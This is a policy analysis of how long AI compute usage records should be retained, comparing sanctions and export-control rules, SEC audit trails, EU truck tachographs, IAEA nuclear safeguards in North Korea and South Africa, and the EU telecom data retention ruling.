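For almost eleven months, companies could lawfully delete sanctions records halfway through the period in which the government could still penalize them. The main argument for matching the retention period to the limitation period is that a long limitation period is of little use if the evidence is gone. Companies may also need old records to defend themselves. Of the six export-control and sanctions cases with known detection lags, two took more than five years to come to light, and none took more than ten.

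The limitation period also gives a reason to stop keeping records once it ends, because a record can then no longer support a penalty for the original violation. The record may still matter if a developer builds a new model from old weights.

However, equal retention and limitation periods help only if they start on the same date. Both are already five years under US export controls, but in the example above, the exporter's retention period starts with the export and the limitation period starts with the illegal resale.

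Keeping ordinary business records for ten years seems a moderate burden. Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) reports that OFAC received three comments on the rule and changed nothing. Three is very few for a duty that falls on "every person engaging in any transaction" subject to US sanctions rules, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years*.

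Companies have raised two problems that would also affect compute records. Compliance Alliance's *OFAC’s Interim Final Rule* questions which records banks have to keep for the longer period. A compute rule could avoid that uncertainty by naming the records, as Part 762 does for firearms. The second problem is that retention rules can conflict with other laws. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *OFAC Final Rule Extends Recordkeeping Requirements to 10 Years* (2025), OFAC does not excuse a company from keeping records for ten years, even if EU rules require it to delete them sooner. A data center in Europe could face the same conflict, especially over prompts and other personal data.

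Matching therefore makes more sense for allocation and billing records than for detailed telemetry or the contents of customers' work.

Congress is considering the same extension for export controls. In April, the Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026) announced a bill that would raise the limitation period from five years to ten for civil and criminal cases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 on April 22, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8202* (2026). In June, Mackenzie offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

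Senators Husted and Warner introduced a matching bill on August 7, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Statute of Limitations Extension* (2026) would give prosecutors ten years from the latest date of the violation to bring an indictment. In civil cases, BIS could meet the deadline by issuing a charging letter, its formal notice of an alleged violation.

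These proposals would change the limitation period but not Part 762, so BIS would have to extend the retention period separately. If BIS took as long as OFAC did, exporters could keep deleting five-year-old records for almost eleven months after the law changed.

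## How long must financial firms keep their audit trails?

US brokers must keep most of their records for three or six years. Since March 2026, the exchanges that run the central database of US stock and options orders have been allowed to delete its data after three years. Firms must keep records of a swap until five years after the contract ends, and swaps can run for decades. Financial audit trails resemble compute usage records more closely than export papers do, because they log a continuous stream of activity by many customers.

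### Three years or six

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4, which dates from 1948, sets how long brokers must keep records. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the text in force in July 2026, sets most periods by type of record. The last column below is a rough translation to compute, which the rule does not cover.

| Brokers' records | Period | Closest compute record |
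|---|---|---|
| Daily record of trades, ledgers, securities positions | 6 years | Allocation logs |
| Order tickets, business messages, contracts | 3 years | Job requests, telemetry, rental contracts |
| Account-opening records | 6 years after the account closes | Customer identity checks |
| Compliance manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them | Instructions for estimating training compute |
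| Reports on unusual account activity | 18 months | Alerts about possible training runs |
| Charter and minute books | Life of the firm and its successors | Records of who owns the operator |

The three-year class would be long enough for the short case calculated earlier, in which the first day's record has to last 17 months. In the long case that record has to last 78 months, so even the six-year class would be six months too short.

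A broker doesn't have to store the unusual-activity reports if it can produce them promptly on request. It must also explain any later changes to its computer system that affected the reports. An operator could similarly delete a compute total and keep the logs it was calculated from. Keeping only the total, as the EU's code of practice allows, would be much worse.

Brokers must keep records in the three- and six-year classes in "an easily accessible place" for the first two years, after which they can archive them. Under the same rule, compute records would often be in the archive when an inspector asked for them, since four of the six export-control and sanctions violations with known detection lags took more than two years to detect. A few days' delay in retrieval matters little, but being unable to find the right file could matter a lot. Brokers with electronic systems must therefore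 keep the information needed to locate each record. They must also be able to produce any stored record immediately, whatever its age, so archiving gives them less leeway than it did with paper records.

### Unalterable storage or a record of every change

Until the SEC amended the rule in October 2022, brokers that stored records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now use an ordinary system if it keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including the name of the person responsible where applicable. The trail must be complete enough to re-create the original record. Both types of system must automatically verify that records are stored completely and accurately, and both need a backup or an equivalent safeguard.

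Suppose a cloud provider discovers that it has billed 400 chips to the wrong customer. With unalterable storage, it adds a correction and leaves the original entry unchanged, while with the newer audit-trail option, it edits the entry and the system saves both versions. An inspector can see the mistake either way. Unalterable storage seems better for hashes and raw telemetry, which should never need editing, but an audit trail is more practical for bills, which providers often revise.

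Neither option helps if the operator forged the first entry.

The rule also covers records that a broker stores on another company's servers. The storage company must generally give the SEC a signed statement that the records belong to the broker and that it will help the SEC get them, or at least not obstruct the SEC. AI developers often keep their logs with the cloud company that rents them chips, so a compute rule would need a similar requirement. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its old records until their retention periods end.

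### Following one order through many firms

Records at separate firms are hard to combine. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes earlier attempts to assemble a market-wide picture as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. The agency proposed Rule 613 in May 2010, 20 days after the "flash crash", in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The rule, adopted in 2012, required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It works as follows:

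1. Each firm that handles an order records what it did: received or created the order, sent it elsewhere, changed it, canceled it or carried it out.
2. The firm reports these events to a central database by 8 a.m. the next day.
3. The database matches the order numbers that firms report when one passes an order to another. It links the events into a chain and gives the whole chain a single number.
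4. Firms correct their errors by 8 a.m. on the third day after the trade. Regulators get the corrected, linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth.

Regulators can also follow one customer across several brokers. The broker turns the customer's tax number into a coded value, and a separate system turns that value into a second code, which stays the same wherever the customer trades. A regulator who wants the customer's name has to ask the broker.

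Cloud providers could report jobs in this way, giving the start, end and number of chips for each. If a customer split a training run among three providers, an inspector could add up the pieces. But only part of the CAT's method would carry over. When a broker passes an order to an exchange, both report the handover. The parts of a split training run may involve no handover that the providers can see, so the customer code would be the only link between them. A developer could break that link by using three shell companies, each with its own code. The CAT already has a mild form of this problem, because a foreign customer who gives different brokers different identity documents can end up with several codes.

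### What the trail costs, and the cut to three years

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Trading had grown much faster than expected, and the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022.

Cloud fees were $135 million in 2024, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), or about 88 cents per million events. If 10,000 AI chips each logged one reading a second, they would produce about 315 billion readings a year. At the same price, those records would cost around $280,000 a year, or $28 per chip, which is little for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose, since linking orders takes far more processing than storing chip readings, but cost does not look like a strong reason to delete such records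 quickly.

The exchanges still tried to save money, partly by keeping data for less time. The original plan required them to keep CAT data online for six years. In September 2025 the SEC let them move it to cheaper "cold" storage after three years and delete it after five, as National Law Review reports. In March 2026 the SEC let them delete everything older than three years. They can delete some bulky data sooner, including options market makers' quotes after six months and interim copies after 15 days.

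A public comment to the SEC, *Consolidated Audit Trail Data Retention and Cost Optimization*, puts the projected savings from the March storage changes at $23.5 million to $32 million a year, about a fifth to a quarter of the $122 million for cloud hosting in the final 2025 budget. Much of the remaining hosting money presumably pays for processing, so a compute regulator might save more by collecting simpler records than by shortening retention. The 2026 budget is down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

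The SEC concluded that the March package as a whole struck a reasonable balance between lower costs and the trail's usefulness to regulators. After three years, investigators can still ask brokers for records of completed trades, which brokers keep for six years. But by the three-year point, brokers may also have thrown away their order tickets, including those for orders that were never completed.

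### Privacy, lawsuits and the plan to replace Rule 613

SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, says in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that it has pressed the SEC for years about privacy and data risks. A group of investors sued in Texas in 2024, arguing that the SEC had no authority to create the CAT and that collecting everyone's trades was an unreasonable search. In February 2026 the court extended a pause in the case until July 15.

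The SEC maintains that securities law gives it the authority, but it has removed most of the personal data. In 2020 it allowed the exchanges to stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals, and in January 2026 it extended this to foreigners and companies and let the exchanges delete the details already in the database. The customer codes remain, though the exchanges asked for comments on abolishing them. Industry groups objected that regulators would then send brokers more requests for data.

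SIFMA (2026) proposed a secure system that would let regulators request the identities behind trading they had flagged in the CAT. Cloud providers could similarly keep customers' names while a central body held only codes and chip-hours. The providers would have to keep the names for at least as long as the central body kept its data, or an inspector might find a suspicious run and be unable to learn who was responsible.

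In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 plan for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers. The SEC approved a new plan in March 2026, under which the exchanges and FINRA together pay a third, buyers' brokers a third and sellers' brokers a third. The brokers' share expires in March 2028. Opponents have already challenged the new plan.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that the consolidated audit trail would continue, but the SEC would own and run it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. The proposal would settle who pays, but it is unlikely to satisfy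 people whose main worry is surveillance, because it would give a government agency direct control of the database.

Firms would also have to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time and save the synchronization logs for at least three years. Compute records from several sites would need a similar standard, although an error of a second hardly matters when adding up the compute used in a run that lasted weeks. Clock errors matter more for power data, because at 20 readings a second, an error of 50 milliseconds shifts the data by one reading. If the synchronization logs are deleted before the readings, an inspector can no longer be sure that two sites' readings line up.

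### The life of the contract plus five years

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, requires firms to keep records of each swap until at least five years after it ends. If two banks sign a ten-year swap in January 2027, they must keep its records until at least January 2042. If the five years started at signing, the banks could delete the records halfway through the contract.

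The CFTC also requires swap dealers to have real-time electronic access to the records during the contract and for two years afterward. For the remaining three years, they must be able to retrieve a record within three business days. A compute rule could copy these requirements more easily than the vaguer "easily accessible place".

Other financial rules mostly use fixed periods:

| Rule | Records | Period |
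|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Most broker records | 3 or 6 years |
| CAT, since March 2026 | Orders and trades | 3 years, then deletion allowed |
| CFTC swap rule | Records of each swap | Life of the swap plus 5 years |
| US audit rule | Auditors' working papers | 7 years after the audit ends |
| EU trading rules | Orders, calls and messages | 5 years, or up to 7 for some records if a regulator asks |

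The swap rule is useful for compute because chips and models, like swaps, stay in use for some time. A regulator could require operators to keep a run's allocation records for as long as the model is in service, plus five years. If the developer retires the model 16 months after release, the median in the sample of commercial models mentioned earlier, the record from the run's first day would be kept for 80 months in the short case and 92 in the long one, which would be long enough in both cases.

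It is hard to decide when a model's life ends. Both parties to a swap know when it terminates, and each has money at stake. But a developer can withdraw a model from sale and keep using it internally, and if it has published the weights, other people may run copies indefinitely. Also, only the developer would know the retirement date, not the cloud provider. A variant in Rule 17a-4 might suit providers better, because they would know the dates it depends on. Firms must keep certain agreements on security-based swaps until three years after both the agreement and every transaction under it have ended.

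### Have old trails led to enforcement?

Trading records have helped regulators bring cases. The SEC notes that regulators use CAT data to investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders they plan to cancel to mislead others about demand. The SEC's older request system covers only completed trades, so it misses the canceled orders that make up the offense. Enforcing compute rules also requires records of abandoned runs and discarded synthetic data, which can count toward a model's compute total.

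In December 2022, the SEC charged two men over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. One allegedly passed on his employer's trading plans so that the other could trade first. The SEC said its staff uncovered the trading using the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers began reporting to the CAT in June 2020, so any broker data it provided for the case was at most two and a half years old.

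Older records mattered in the case of Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom US authorities accused of spoofing the futures market on the day of the flash crash. Police arrested him in April 2015, almost five years later, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The CAT doesn't cover futures, but under a three-year limit, futures order data from the day of the crash could have been deleted in 2013.

Missing records have also hurt investigations. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to preserve employees' business messages on personal phones. According to the SEC, this failure delayed its access to evidence in other investigations and sometimes kept it from ever getting the evidence.

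These cases don't show how often investigators need trading records more than three years old. The SEC's choice of three years is weak evidence that three years would be enough for compute records. Regulators routinely search the CAT for suspicious patterns, so they can find many violations while the data are recent. Compute inspectors are unlikely to manage this, and three of the six known export-control and sanctions lags were longer than three years.

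### Where compute differs from trading

Brokers would keep most of these records anyway. In *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), the SEC describes them as largely standard and says any prudent business would have them. The same is true of a cloud provider's bills, but much less so of detailed telemetry, which operators collect to keep machines running and may have no reason to store for years.

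Brokers also need a license, and examiners inspect them routinely. A broker that loses its records can be forced out of business. Data centers generally don't need a comparable license to train AI models, so a regulator may not know which operators should have records.

Every trade has a buyer and a seller who both want the right amount of money or shares, so a false record at one firm will usually conflict with a true one at another. When a developer rents chips, its records can be used to check the provider's, but a developer that trains on its own chips has no such counterparty. The closest may be its electricity supplier, whose bills show how much power the site used but not what it was used for.

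The law defines spoofing, and investigators know they need the times, sizes and cancellations of orders to prove it. But there are few settled rules about which uses of compute are violations. A regulator that doesn't know what it will be looking for has some reason to keep raw records rather than a few chosen totals, at least while the rules are being developed.

A central compute database would take time to build. SIFMA points out that the CAT took almost 14 years from proposal to completion, even though the industry's firms already had licenses and standard records. A rule modeled on Rule 17a-4 that required each cloud provider to keep its own allocation and billing records could start much sooner, because most providers already create them.

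## How long do trucks and nuclear facilities keep records for inspectors?

A truck in the EU stores about a year of driving records, and its operator must keep downloaded copies for 12 months from the time of recording. Nuclear facilities must keep their records for at least five years. Both periods suit routine checks but are too short when inspectors have to establish a facility's entire history, as they did in South Africa after 1991 and North Korea from 1992.

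### What a truck's recorder stores

Under EU rules from 2006, truck and bus drivers may normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. Inspectors check this with the tachograph, a device in the cab that records the vehicle's speed and distance and the driver's activity. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) governs its use.

The device stores its data in a vehicle unit, which stays in the truck and records everyone who drives it, and on a driver card, a smart card that the driver carries from truck to truck. Both store a new entry each time a driver switches between driving, other work and rest.

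EU law sets the minimum memory of a truck's vehicle unit and driver card in days, assuming a fixed number of entries per day. The consolidated technical rules (European Union, 2020) require a vehicle unit to hold 365 days of driver activity at 256 changes a day, or 93,440 changes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires a driver card to hold at least 28 days at 93 changes a day, or 2,604 changes. When either memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

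A driver who switches activity 140 times a day would fill a minimum-size card in under 19 days. The card must also have room for at least 84 periods of vehicle use, enough for three a day over 28 days. A driver who uses six trucks a day could fill that part in two weeks.

Second-by-second speed records take up far more space, so the vehicle unit has to keep them only for the last 24 hours of driving. At nine hours a day, that covers less than three working days.

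### Downloading before the memory is full

Operators have to copy the data before the device overwrites it. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010) requires them to download data at least every 28 days from driver cards and every 90 days from vehicle units, counting only days with recorded activity. Detailed speed data are exempt, but operators must download often enough that no other data are lost, so the driver with 140 changes a day can't wait the full 28 days.

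If a memory holds M days of activity and the operator downloads it every D days, a download that is d days late loses:

**days lost = D + d − M** (or none, if the result is negative)

| Device | Memory (M) | Longest download interval (D) | How late a download can be without losing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older driver card | 28 days | 28 days | 0 days |
| Newest driver card | 56 days | 28 days | 28 days |
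| Vehicle unit | 365 days | 90 days | 275 days |

The table assumes average activity and the minimum required memory. The capacity of the newest card comes from *Tachograph cards*, by the German motor authority KBA.

If an operator downloads an older card on day 35 instead of day 28, the first seven days are gone from the card. The truck's vehicle unit still shows when the driver was driving, but it does not store activities that drivers enter by hand, such as a morning spent loading in a warehouse. The operator may have no copy of any manual entries from those seven days, so an inspector could mistake a morning of work for rest.

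The vehicle unit keeps data for much longer than the time between downloads, which also helps inspectors catch forgery. A download copies the data along with a digital signature and leaves the original in place. Because the unit holds a year of data and downloads happen every 90 days, an inspector who reads the unit directly can compare its data with roughly the last four files in the operator's office. If the unit deleted its data after each download, the inspector would have only the operator's copy.

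The European Union's 2006 regulation on driving times requires operators to keep downloaded data for at least 12 months "following recording", so the period starts when the device makes the entry. If an operator downloads a vehicle unit's data on day 90, it has to keep the first day's entries for only about nine more months. The operator's archive can lawfully lack the newest 90 days of vehicle data, which exist only in the truck, so an inspector who wants a complete year may need data from both the archive and the truck.

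### From 28 days to 56 at the roadside

Truck drivers previously had to show inspectors their records for the current day and the 28 days before it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020) extended the 28 days to 56, citing the need for effective enforcement. The longer period has applied since December 31, 2024, according to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *New requirements applying to tachographs*.

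The rule on weekly rest shows why a 28-day window could be too short. Under the 2006 text, a driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week after that week. If the short rest begins on the Saturday of week one, the driver has until the Sunday of week four, which is day 28, so nobody can prove a violation before day 29. The short rest falls outside a 28-day window after day 34, so roadside inspectors have six days to catch the violation, compared with 34 days under a 56-day window.

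The day a run crosses a compute threshold is the equivalent of the make-up deadline. If a run takes 60 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, an inspector who can see only the last 56 days of records will never see all 60 days at once.

Many drivers still carry cards designed for the old 28-day window. KBA says that Germany began using the 56-day version on August 21, 2023, and driver cards are valid for up to five years, so a 28-day card could remain in use until August 2028. The cards count driving days rather than calendar days, which reduces the shortfall. Someone who drives five days a week has 40 driving days in eight weeks, so a 28-day card is missing about 12 of them.

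The Commission acknowledged this problem in guidance that trans.info describes. The operator may send the driver the downloaded data electronically, or the driver may carry printouts. This only works if the operator made its earlier downloads on time.

National authorities have to replace a lost or faulty driver card within eight working days of a request, but it is hard to add memory to an AI chip already in a data center. A regulator designing on-chip logs would therefore have to include enough memory for the longest period of records that inspectors might want during the chip's life.

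### The same calculation for a chip

No commercial chip keeps a usage log for inspectors, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a chip has one megabyte of protected log memory and each entry takes up 64 bytes, enough for a time, a hash and a count of operations. The memory lasts:

**days of memory = memory size ÷ (bytes per entry × entries per day)**

The last column shows the share of entries lost if the operator downloads the log every 90 days, as with vehicle units.

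| One entry every | Data per day | How long 1 MB lasts | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1,536 bytes | 651 days | None |
| Minute | 92,160 bytes | 11 days | 88% |
| Second | 5.5 MB | 4.3 hours | 99.8% |

A chip that records one entry a minute in one megabyte of memory would have no entries left from a run that ended two weeks before the download. The designer could shorten the download interval to ten days, add memory, or record less often. At one entry a minute, the chip needs about 11 megabytes to cover a 90-day download interval and a 30-day margin for late downloads. Recording every 11 minutes instead would make one megabyte last 120 days. That is often enough to add up chip-hours, but not to show how training activity varied over time.

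The margin matters more for chips than for trucks. A late download from a driver's card usually affects only that driver, and the truck has a second copy of most of the data. A data center would probably use the same software to download records from thousands of chips, so one failure could delay all of them. No second device would have the missing entries.

A tachograph's vehicle unit also records the odometer reading every midnight. If a week of driver activity is missing, the readings before and after the gap still show how far the truck went. A chip could similarly store a running count of its operations that never resets. In the one-entry-a-minute example, about 79 of every 90 days are lost. An H100 running at 50% utilization for those 79 days would add 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to its counter. If 10,000 chips showed the same increase, the inspector would know that the operator had done 3.4 ×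 10²⁵ FLOP of work during the missing days, more than three times the EU threshold, but not whether that work was training.

An operator could also deliberately fill the log to push out an incriminating entry. A one-megabyte log holds 15,625 entries of 64 bytes. If the chip adds an entry each time a job starts, the operator could overwrite the whole log in under four and a half hours by starting one trivial job a second.

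The tachograph rules partly protect against flooding, where new entries are added to erase old ones. For some irregularities, such as inserting an invalid card, the vehicle unit keeps only the ten most recent events, so ten new ones would erase an old one. For speeding, it also keeps the five most serious events of the past 365 days, so even a hundred minor ones would not erase those. A chip log could likewise reserve space for the longest or largest jobs of the past year. Making entries at fixed times rather than at the start of each job would also prevent flooding.

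EU rules also cover broken tachographs. The driver must record the missing periods by hand, and the operator must have the device repaired on the road if the truck cannot return to base within a week. A chip rule would need similar requirements for faulty logs, or operators could blame every gap on a malfunction.

### Accounting and operating records at nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its checks are called safeguards. The model for its agreements with these countries, a 1972 document known as INFCIRC/153, requires two kinds of record for each facility:

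- Accounting records show how much material the facility has. They cover every receipt, shipment and other change, the measurements behind each physical stocktaking, and any corrections.
- Operating records show how the facility arrived at those amounts. They include the operating data used to work out changes in the material, the calibration of tanks and instruments, and the steps taken during a stocktaking.

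INFCIRC/153 requires nuclear facilities to keep both accounting and operating records for at least five years. A compute allocation log is closer to an accounting record, and the utilization measurements behind a FLOP estimate are closer to an operating record. A total is hard to check once the measurements behind it are gone, as in the earlier example of the EU's code of practice.

The EU has its own nuclear inspectors under the Euratom treaty. The Commission's 2005 safeguards regulation also required operators to keep accounting and operating records for at least five years. The regulation the Commission replaced it with in 2025 cannot allow a shorter period in member states without nuclear weapons, because their joint agreement with Euratom and the IAEA contains the same five-year minimum.

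Inspectors use the records to calculate a material balance, usually about once a year:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 35 and then measures 104.6, it has 0.4 kilograms unaccounted for. Some difference is normal because no measurement is exact.

Several years of balances can reveal a theft too small to detect in one year's balance. Suppose someone removes two kilograms a year from a plant whose annual balance has a standard error of three kilograms. After one year, the loss is smaller than the standard error. After five years, ten kilograms are missing, more than the eight that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. If the errors in different years are independent, the combined standard error is then 6.7 kilograms. After nine years, the loss is 18 kilograms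 and the standard error is nine. Nine years of records would therefore give inspectors noticeably better evidence than five.

Countries report each month's changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end, so the agency has its own copy of the figures. After five years, it may still have the totals when the facility has deleted the measurements needed to recalculate them.

### North Korea's 90 grams

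A country has to declare all its existing nuclear material when its safeguards agreement takes effect. The IAEA then has to judge whether the declaration is correct (the listed material exists in the stated amounts) and complete (nothing is missing from the list). Inspectors can check correctness by measuring the material they are shown, but to check completeness they have to work out what the country could have produced in the past.

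North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. The country had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon since 1986, and such reactors produce plutonium in their fuel. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the separation plant and analyzed the particles they collected. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. If t is the number of years since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

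**ratio = e^(0.0485t) − 1**

That is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. The analysis instead pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium North Korea presented also did not match the waste supposedly from the same operation.

The particles could show when the separations happened, but not how much plutonium North Korea had obtained. US intelligence agencies thought it might have been enough for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and the next month announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

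The best remaining evidence was the fuel in the reactor. Measurements of selected fuel rods could have shown how long each had been there, and so whether North Korea had secretly replaced part of the fuel during a shutdown in 1989. But in May and June 1994, North Korea removed roughly 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed. Although the rods still existed, nobody could reliably tell where in the reactor each had been, and the IAEA reported that it could no longer use this method to reconstruct the reactor's history.

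In May 2008, during later negotiations, North Korea gave the US about 18,000 pages of operating records for the reactor and the separation plant, going back 22 years, to 1986. The Washington Post reported that US scientists had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages, which raised questions about a separate uranium program. Digital copies would not have provided this physical evidence.

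### South Africa's twelve years of enrichment

South Africa gave inspectors far more help. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect that September. By then it had secretly dismantled six nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in March 1993. The IAEA had to determine whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, the material used in the weapons.

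A pilot plant near Pretoria produced this uranium from 1978 until early 1990, with a long interruption after a technical failure in 1979. Inspectors used the plant's historical accounting and operating records to estimate how much it could have made. Their first calculations did not balance, and resolving the discrepancy depended partly on the depleted uranium left over from enrichment.

Uranium-235, the form that bombs need, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. An enrichment plant moves some of it into the product and leaves the rest in the depleted uranium, so:

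**uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 fed in − uranium-235 left behind**

A small error in measuring leftover depleted uranium can make an honest operator appear to be hiding material. Suppose a plant leaves 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and its records put the uranium-235 content 0.025 percentage points too low. The calculation would then show 25 kilograms more uranium-235 in the product than the plant made, about enough for a bomb. Since the depleted uranium was still there, inspectors could measure it again.

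In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration. The government had destroyed most of its technical documents on the weapons before the disclosure, but it had kept the production records, which mattered more for checking the declared amount.

### Why five years was not enough

Five years of records, counted back from September 1991, would have started in September 1986 and missed more than eight of the twelve years between South Africa's first highly enriched uranium and the plant's closure. An operator with only those records could not have shown that its earlier production was as low as it said.

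In North Korea, a five-year retention period would have been less of a problem at first. Counted back from May 1992, it would have covered all the suspected separations, though not the reactor's first year or so. The main obstacles were false statements and refused access, which a longer retention period would not have fixed. But the dispute lasted so long that by 2008, a five-year period would have allowed North Korea to delete all records from before 2003, including those of the suspected separations.

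Neither country's new agreement required it to have kept its earlier records, because the five-year minimum applied only once the agreement was in force. South Africa's records survived because the operator had kept them for its own reasons.

| Record | Main use | Age or retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's second-by-second speed | Reconstructing very recent driving | Last 24 hours of movement |
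| Driver's records at the roadside | Routine checks of hours and rest | Current day and previous 56 days |
| Operator's tachograph downloads | Inspections at the office | At least 12 months |
| Nuclear accounting and operating records | Regular material balances | At least 5 years |
| South African enrichment records | Checking a declaration for completeness | Up to about 13 years old in 1991 |
| North Korean reactor records | Checking a declaration for completeness | Up to 22 years old in 2008 |

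Routine checks can work with short retention periods because inspectors come back often. A driver who regularly skips rest will probably do it again, so losing last year's records does little harm. However, these checks need detailed records, because a weekly total would not show a break that was 15 minutes too short.

A completeness check can use coarser records, but they must go back to the beginning. The nuclear inspectors mainly needed to know how much material had gone in and come out. For compute, the equivalent is the allocation log. A gap of a few months in that log could hide a forbidden run, even if the other ten years of records were perfect.

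### What a computation leaves behind

Nuclear inspectors could test old records against physical evidence that lasts for decades. Plutonium particles stayed on surfaces in North Korea, and South Africa's depleted uranium was still in storage. A finished computation leaves little such evidence. The chips look much the same afterward, and new work soon overwrites their memory. Any wear probably reveals more about how heavily a chip was used over its life than about what it ran in a particular month.

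The model is the main product left after training, but a developer can copy its weights to another country or delete them. Even with the weights, an inspector can't read the number of training tokens from them.

The electricity supplier's records are a better independent check. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so it would use about 5.6 gigawatt-hours in the roughly three weeks it needs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would contradict a claim that the chips were idle, though perhaps not a claim that they were serving customers. Unlike the depleted uranium, last year's power draw can't be measured again, so the evidence is lost if both the operator and the supplier delete their readings.

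Compute inspectors would therefore depend on records more than nuclear inspectors do. That is a reason to keep allocation logs for more than five years, at least if a future agreement requires operators to declare their past training runs. The logs would need little storage. If a data center runs 10,000 jobs a day and each log entry takes 200 bytes, 20 years of entries would come to about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

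Inspectors under an agreement that began in 2030 could not recover logs that operators had deleted in 2028. South Africa's operator happened to have kept twelve years of production records, but a cloud provider that keeps logs for the common default of 90 days would have almost no activity history to declare. A government that expects to join such an agreement could require operators to start keeping allocation logs several years before it takes effect.

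## Why was the EU's telecom data retention directive annulled, and does the reasoning reach compute records?

The EU's highest court annulled the telecom data retention directive in 2014 because it made phone and internet companies store records about almost everyone, including people not suspected of any crime, and set few limits on who could use the records. The same reasoning would count against long retention of compute records that identify individual people or contain their prompts. It applies much less to company-level records of large chip clusters, which an EU law could probably require operators to keep for several years.

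### What the directive required

EU privacy law normally makes phone and internet companies erase or anonymize records of a communication once they no longer need them to deliver it or bill for it. Directive 2006/24/EC, which the EU adopted eight months after the London bombings of July 2005, made a broad exception. Each member state had to pass a law requiring the companies to keep:

- the source and destination of calls, text messages and emails, with the names and addresses of subscribers
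- the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) that the companies had assigned to their users
- the date, time, duration and type of each communication
- the identity of the equipment and, for mobile phones, the location of the cell where the call began

The directive also required companies to keep records of unanswered calls if they already logged them, but it did not allow them to keep the content of communications. Governments could choose any retention period from six months to two years, counted from the date of the communication.

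An allocation log is similar, since it shows who used the machines and when, but not what they computed.

### The 2014 judgment

A campaign group, Digital Rights Ireland, challenged the retention rules in Ireland, and more than 11,000 people joined a challenge in Austria. Courts in both countries asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. The reasoning in the CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) has four main steps:

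1. Storing the records interfered with both rights, even if they held nothing sensitive and caused nobody any inconvenience. Official access to them was a further interference. The court considered the interference particularly serious, because the records as a whole could reveal people's habits, homes, movements and relationships.
2. The directive did not destroy the core of either right, since it excluded content and required some basic data security.
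3. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records could help. Some people could escape the rules by communicating anonymously, but that did not make the directive unsuitable.
4. The directive still went beyond what was strictly necessary, so it was invalid.

The fourth step rested on several failures:

- The directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to serious crime. It made no exception for those with a duty of professional secrecy, such as lawyers.
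- It did not limit official access to precisely defined serious offenses, or require a court or independent body to approve access first.
- The six-month minimum applied to every type of data, however useful it was likely to be. Nor did governments have to base their choice between six and 24 months on objective criteria.
- Companies could weigh the cost when deciding how well to protect the data. The directive did not ensure that they destroyed it irreversibly at the end of the period, and they could store it outside the EU.

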